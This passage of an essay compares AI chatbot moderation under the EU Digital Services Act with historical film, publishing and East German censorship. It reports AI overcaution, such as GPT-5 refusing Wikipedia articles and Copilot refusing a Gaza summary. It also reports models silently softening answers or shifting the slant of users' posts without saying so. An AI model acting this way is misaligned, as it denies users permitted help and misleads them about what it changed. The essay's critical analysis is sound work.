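Article 17 protects information that the user provided, but a chatbot's user provides only the prompt, and the chatbot writes the answer. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) identifies this as a basic difficulty in applying the DSA to generative AI. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, agree that a model's outputs don't meet the definition of hosted material, but argue that stored prompts do, as do custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and can share.

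No court appears to have settled the question. On those readings, the duty would probably apply as follows:

| What the company or chatbot does | Would Article 17 require reasons? |
|---|---|
| Stops a user from sharing a custom GPT | Very probably, since the user provided it |
| Suspends an account over its prompts | Probably, if storing prompts counts as hosting |
| Refuses to answer a prompt | Unclear, since this might count as partly suspending the service |
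| Gives a milder answer than the user wanted | Probably not, since the answer is the model's |
| Reverses the argument of a post it was polishing | Probably not, since the user's original remains intact |

The duty is therefore weakest where silent alteration is most likely. Users will probably notice anyway if their custom GPT is blocked, but they may not notice if an AI system changes which side their post supports.

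On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that it was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports an average of about 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to 30 September.

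From January 2027 OpenAI must assess risks, including those to fundamental rights and elections, and pay for independent audits. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* gives the maximum fine as 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. But the designation doesn't settle whether Article 17 applies to ChatGPT's answers, because the article covers only hosting services and lawyers disagree about whether search engines qualify. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add that the Commission has not designated the chat function separately, though OpenAI may have to assess it as a related system.

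### Contesting a decision by OpenAI

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, lists moderation actions such as limiting an account, preventing someone from sharing content, blocking search results and restricting a custom GPT. OpenAI "may" notify the user with reasons, and the user can appeal by email or through customer support. The listed actions don't include softening, shortening or redirecting answers.

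The procedure for custom GPTs is more definite. According to OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*, the creator receives an email with an appeal link and may still be able to use the GPT privately during the review. But OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs, the feature that best fits the DSA's rules.

Even a good appeals process is slow compared with a conversation. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* gives a target of ten working days for reviewing complaints and appeals from British users. Someone who needs a paragraph this afternoon will reword the request or try another chatbot. An appeal is more useful to someone who has lost an account or keeps running into the same mistaken block. OpenAI could also use complaints about answers to find rules that work badly, even if its decision came too late for the person complaining.

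Outside researchers might find some of the alterations that users miss. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the designation will let approved researchers request data from OpenAI to study the risks its service poses to society. If the Commission accepts that the chat function is part of those risks, researchers could look across many conversations for patterns that no single user could see.

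## Which historical lessons apply to AI systems

Researchers who get access to ChatGPT conversations will need some idea of what to look for, and the history of film, publishing and broadcasting suggests one. The argument from history runs as follows:

1. Gatekeepers who edited works into compliance also changed things that their declared purpose did not require.
2. They did so because of how the job was set up. People blamed them for what they passed but seldom for what they cut, their rules were vague, a few offices controlled access to the audience, and the audience didn't know what had changed.
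3. AI systems that silently alter answers operate under similar conditions.
4. We should therefore expect these systems to change more than their makers' declared purposes require.

The historian Robert Darnton, who compared three systems of censorship in *Censors at Work* (2014), would probably distrust an argument this general. In his introduction, reprinted in Sampsonia Way's *Excerpt* (2014), he writes that there is no general model of how authorities repress books, and warns that the history of controlling books won't yield conclusions we can apply directly to digital communication.

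### Darnton's comparison of censors

Darnton's three systems are those of eighteenth-century France, British India and Communist East Germany. Timothy Garton Ash, reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books, writes that the French royal censors were often writers. They initialled every page of a manuscript and suggested improvements as they read. In India, officials reviewed books for a catalogue that had more than 200,000 titles by 1905. Their comments were often appreciative, but the government became much harsher as nationalist protests grew, and a travelling singer got three years in prison for a subversive song.

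In June 1990, a few months before German reunification, Darnton visited the East German censorship office and interviewed two of its officials, Christina Horn and Hans-Jürgen Wesener. He described the visit in The New York Review of Books. The country's constitution prohibited censorship, but no printer would accept a book without an authorisation slip from the censorship office. The officials blocked only about six of the 200 to 250 manuscripts of new East German fiction they received each year.

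Horn changed the wording of many others. She turned "opponents of Stalinism" into "contradictors of their era", and a critical discussion of Soviet history in the 1930s into a discussion of early twentieth-century history. A reader of the new phrase could not have guessed that it referred to the decade of Stalin's purges.

Darnton concludes that states shaped literature largely through negotiation, but the East German government could also punish people severely. Walter Janka, who ran the country's main publishing house, spent five years in solitary confinement. Amadieu (2016), in *Dialogue avec les censeurs*, a review of the French edition of Darnton's book, suggests distinguishing censors' work on texts from the punishments a particular state attaches to that work. The argument from history depends on this distinction, because neither Breen nor an AI company could imprison anyone.

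Darnton also reserves the word "censorship" for states. Amadieu objects that the Catholic Church's Index of forbidden books had no legal force in nineteenth-century France but still put pressure on authors and readers. The historian Ada Palmer goes further in Ex Urbe's *Tools for Thinking About Censorship* and rejects any distinction between state and private censorship. The Hollywood and broadcasting offices were private, so private ownership doesn't distinguish AI companies from them, whether or not we call what those offices did censorship.

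### Did the editing go beyond its purpose?

Breen objected to drunken journalists in *His Girl Friday*, a sponsor had Coca-Cola bottles removed from *Noon on Doomsday*, and New York's examiners cut the references to Judaism from a passage by Singer. These cases show that gatekeepers sometimes went well beyond protecting morals or sparing people distress. They don't show how often this happened, because historians write about the disputes that make good stories. Maltby complains that critics judge Hollywood's output from 1930 to 1934 by about 25 films, roughly one per cent of the total.

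*His Girl Friday* is better evidence than most because Maltby chose it for being ordinary, but it is still only one film. A random sample of the PCA's 19,500 files would be more informative than any number of famous cases. Such a sample is usually impossible for other regimes. Darnton notes that censors' archives are rarely adequate, because censors worked in secret and their secrets usually stayed hidden or were destroyed.

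A gatekeeper's purpose can also be unclear. Horn's office had once kept crime and alcoholism out of East German fiction because the Party regarded them as diseases of capitalist society. That taboo weakened in the 1970s without any announcement. After Gorbachev came to power in 1985, the word "Soviet" became risky. Horn was following her superiors' changing sensitivities, so it is hard to say which of her edits exceeded her purpose. Her account also shows that a regime can become more permissive about one subject as it becomes stricter about another.

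Another objection is that an edited work often shouldn't be compared with the original. If the alternative was a ban, Horn's vague phrase about the early twentieth century looks worse than the manuscript but better than no book. This doesn't refute the claim that gatekeepers changed unrelated content, but it affects estimates of how much harm they did.

### Did the structure cause it?

Hollywood's films might have become more cautious after 1934 even without Breen's letters. RKO's *Little Women*, released in November 1933 and promoted to teachers by post, became one of the year's biggest successes. Other studios followed with literary classics and historical biographies. According to Maltby, they had planned the next season's classics well before the 1934 campaign against indecent films peaked.

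The film companies also had financial reasons to accept stricter editing. On 5 March 1933, with the banks closed and much of the industry close to bankruptcy, Hays called an emergency meeting of the trade association's board. He argued that only stricter enforcement of the Code could keep the public's sympathy and prevent federal intervention in the companies' films and finances. Maltby notes that compromising on film content was less risky for the companies than giving up control of the market.

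Boycotts and market power can therefore explain much of what Breen did, including his concern for newspapermen, without reference to vague rules or an uninformed audience. The ratings that replaced the Code in 1968 support this explanation. Producers kept cutting their films because a stricter rating meant fewer customers.

East Germany helps separate these causes because its censors faced no box office pressure or boycotts. Horn judged manuscripts partly by her sense of the political atmosphere. A book that angered the Party leadership could reduce the office's supply of scarce paper, whereas cutting a sentence carried little risk. She and her colleagues protected themselves by keeping publishers' reports on file and sharing responsibility for decisions. They also removed words as mild as "critical" and "ecology". Vague rules and one-sided blame can evidently produce overcautious editing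 without commercial pressure, though these censors also worked for a police state.

But the same officials sometimes took risks. Wesener approved an outspoken novel by Christoph Hein and didn't tell his boss, Klaus Höpcke, so that Höpcke could truthfully plead ignorance. The office also hid difficult books among hundreds of harmless ones in the annual plan it sent to the Party. By then Horn and Wesener sympathised with the writers more than with the leadership. The job's structure encouraged caution, but it was one cause among several, and officials could resist it.

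### How AI systems differ from the earlier gatekeepers

AI companies have some of the same reasons for caution. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) compares AI refusals with earlier ways of withholding information. American law protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, but a chatbot writes its own text, so its maker may not have that protection. El Touny argues that companies find refusing easier than risking a lawsuit. Some of the refusals Dai and colleagues collected fit this explanation. GPT-5 declined to repeat Wikipedia's article on the "Weinstein effect" because the article's allegations might be defamatory, although they were already public.

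El Touny also argues that censors throughout history have all sought to control narratives and restrict knowledge. The refusals don't establish that AI companies have the same purpose, since fear of lawsuits could also lead to them.

Unlike a television network, an AI company also hears from the people it refuses, which gives it a reason to refuse less. If it softens an answer and the user doesn't notice, it avoids both a lawsuit over the answer and a complaint about a refusal. So when alteration is silent, AI companies are blamed mainly for what they let through, much as broadcasters were, and other differences between the two matter more.

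A chatbot's user both requests the text and reads it first. Someone who asks for an edit of their own post can compare the two versions, whereas cinema-goers had never seen the script. This weakens the analogy to censorship for editing, but much less for questions such as the one about Tiananmen Square, because people usually ask about things they don't know.

When a chatbot softens an answer, nobody who has seen the fuller version is there to object. Hollywood producers, by contrast, argued with Breen, and the East German novelist Christa Wolf had enough influence in 1983 to have *Kassandra* printed with bracketed ellipses at seven places where censors had cut it. This difference strengthens the case for expecting unwanted changes from AI, because negotiation was one of the few things that restrained the PCA.

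The public can sometimes bargain over censorship. In *Negotiating censorial power and its legitimacy*, Luo treats public reactions to the removal of a Chinese drama series as a negotiation with the state. Viewers could react because they knew the series had been removed. Critics of Claude Fable 5's hidden limit also knew about it, because Anthropic had disclosed it in the system card.

Users can also compare rival models, whereas Hollywood's major studios all followed one Code. El Touny asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a report and a magazine article about the use of AI in the war in Gaza. Copilot refused, citing blocked content, and refused again when asked later. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all summarised both. Dai and colleagues also found little overlap in what different models refused. DeepSeek refused about 31 per cent of articles on subjects sensitive in China, compared with 0.4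 per cent for GPT-5, while GPT-4.1's refusals centred on American political figures. In 2024, Zeff and Germain concluded in *We Tested AI Censorship* that chatbot makers were copying one another, so the industry may have become less uniform since then.

Competition makes refusals much less like censorship for people who can switch to another chatbot, though El Touny points out that some people may have access to only one at work or in their country. Competition helps less with silent alteration. The models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested mostly pushed posts in the same political directions, so a second model's answer might have the same slant. Users can also compare answers with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A downloaded copy avoids the company's filters and hidden instructions, but it keeps the preferences the model learned in training.

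One model can edit millions of texts in much the same way, whereas Horn's office handled a few hundred manuscripts a year and its officials had different tastes. A slight preference in a popular model can therefore affect far more writing than any one of those officials did, which strengthens the analogy. But researchers can also give a model the same text a hundred times, which was not possible with a human censor such as Breen.

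A model isn't perfectly consistent either. In 173 of 3,121 cases, GPT-4.1 sometimes repeated and sometimes refused the same article. When Dai and colleagues reran an article on anti-abortion movements that the model had previously copied, it refused 75 times out of 100. A user who tries only once may therefore not see the model's usual response.

On balance, the privacy of AI editing records strengthens the analogy, because Breen's letters were also private until long after audiences had seen the films. Those audiences were in much the same position as AI users today. The two cases may differ more for later historians, because a habit acquired in training needn't leave any record of what it changed in a particular answer. Outside tests can replace some of the missing records, but they cost money. Dai and colleagues estimate that repeating their queries enough to measure random variation could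 multiply the cost a hundredfold, which would bring a year of weekly audits to more than a million dollars.

The comparison between editorial censorship and AI systems is weakest for weapons instructions. Hearing the word "lousy" in a comedy endangered nobody, but a working recipe for a chemical weapon could kill people. Hollywood's closest equivalent to withholding such a recipe was Breen's ban on showing how kidnappers operated.

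However, a rule with a good reason can still block material that the reason doesn't cover. In September 2025 GPT-5 began refusing to repeat Wikipedia's articles "Medical abortion" and "History of abortion", citing dosages and potentially dangerous procedural details. OpenAI's separate moderation filter, which is supposed to allow neutral accounts of violence, flagged biographical material about Joe Biden's family that described a fatal car accident. These might be errors, but they show that a safety rule can also remove history and biography.

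The history of censorship gives us little reason to object to a rule that prevents serious harm, but some reason to check what else the rule removes. The comparison between editorial censorship and AI systems is closer for ordinary questions about politics or history, where the danger is small and the user can't tell what a fuller answer would have contained.

### The best case for altering instead of refusing

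Horn thought she had promoted books by authorising them. She told Darnton that many would never have appeared if she hadn't removed phrases that were certain to enrage the Central Committee. Some authors accepted similar bargains. The Chilean writer Ariel Dorfman let an East German publisher drop one story from a collection so that the others could appear. His editor gave artistic reasons, but Dorfman believed the real objection was political. He knew what he was giving up and thought the remaining stories were worth it.

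The same reasoning supports partial answers from AI. Most people who ask a question with a dangerous part have an innocent reason, and they usually need the safe part too. Refusing the whole question denies them that part because someone else might commit a crime. El Touny would have preferred a summary with a warning about graphic material to Copilot's refusal. Reviewers in OpenAI's study generally found safe-completions more helpful than the refusal-trained model's answers.

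East Germany provides an argument for hiding cuts from readers. Höpcke's office could get risky books published as long as nobody drew attention to them. If a Western newspaper pointed out the heresy in a novel, the Central Committee had to react, and the authorities might pulp the book. A list of Horn's cuts could have had the same effect. Hiding the cuts deceived readers, but it may have been the only way to publish the rest of the book.

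Horn's defence depends on her having protected books from superiors whose rules she couldn't change. An AI company that writes its own rule can't use this defence, because it could relax the rule. The defence works better when a law or a real danger sets the limit. Even then, it usually justifies altering the answer but not hiding the alteration, since few governments would punish a company for telling users that an answer was incomplete. China might be an exception if the notice identified a forbidden subject.

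Darnton credits East Germany's censors with making some remarkable books available, but he concluded that the country had created "a perfect system for stifling literature". Its officials believed they were stimulating literature. They knew which books they had saved but couldn't count the ones writers never attempted. AI companies face a similar temptation to count refusals and overlook incomplete answers.

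### Which lessons carry over

The lesson that edits can conceal value judgements applies most directly to AI systems. Just as Horn could make a political judgement by replacing a date, a model can make one by choosing what to include in a summary. When GPT-5 refused to repeat the article on the "Weinstein effect", it offered a "neutral overview" instead, without explaining why the original was not neutral. The user at least knew that GPT-5 was offering a substitute, whereas DeepSeek gave its replacement text about Taiwan without saying that it was one.

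The lesson about telling readers when text has been cut also applies to AI systems, and such notice may be more useful now than it was then. The seven ellipses in *Kassandra* led East German readers to the West German edition, which visitors smuggled into the country. Readers typed the missing passages on slips of paper and gave them to friends to insert in the right places. This worked because a complete edition existed elsewhere. ABC's viewers in 1975 couldn't turn to a complete version of Monty Python, but a chatbot user who learns that an answer is incomplete can often ask another model within a minute.

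Bambauer (2012) argues in *Orwell's Armchair* that when governments block material on the internet, open censorship, even when it is severe, is preferable to indirect pressure on the companies that carry the material. His subject is state power, so the argument doesn't transfer completely to AI, but his preference for restrictions that people can see still applies.

The lesson about content drift applies in part to AI systems. History gives good reason to suspect that rules and habits will alter content more than anybody intended, and studies of AI editing have found such changes. But history is a poor guide to the direction of those changes. Film and television gatekeepers mostly removed whatever might cause trouble, while the models that revised student essays also made them more alike, which caution alone wouldn't explain. The causes differ too, since a model can acquire a habit in training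 without any official worrying about a boycott.

The lesson about evasion also applies to AI systems, because people can still get around a restriction they know about. One user in El Touny's survey asked ChatGPT about a technical control in the US government's AI plan, got a refusal citing safety, and received an answer after rewording the question. In Hollywood, some of the forbidden meaning also survived the editing, because Sturges and Lubitsch put hints in their films for viewers who could understand them. That comfort doesn't carry over to AI systems, since there is no similar reason for a model's softened answer to contain clues.

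Anticipatory self-censorship mostly does not apply to ordinary chatbot users, who usually lose only a few seconds when a request is rejected. Palmer argues in UChicago News' *Historian Ada Palmer traces censorship of radical ideas across centuries* that most censorship is self-censorship, and that authorities usually cultivate it on purpose. Her example is Descartes, who was so frightened by the Church's condemnation of Galileo that he held back a radical treatise he had just finished and revised it heavily. East German authors also had rewards to consider. Prospect's *Censors at Work* lists permission to travel, a car or a flat among the benefits for cooperating.

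The lesson does apply to people with more at stake, such as a developer who could lose an account their whole business depends on, and it applies even better to the AI companies themselves. A firm that expects trouble from a government, a court or its customers can train a model to avoid a subject before anyone complains, as Serling's colleagues avoided certain plays. Users who later ask about that subject may then get a cautious answer because the firm expected an objection.
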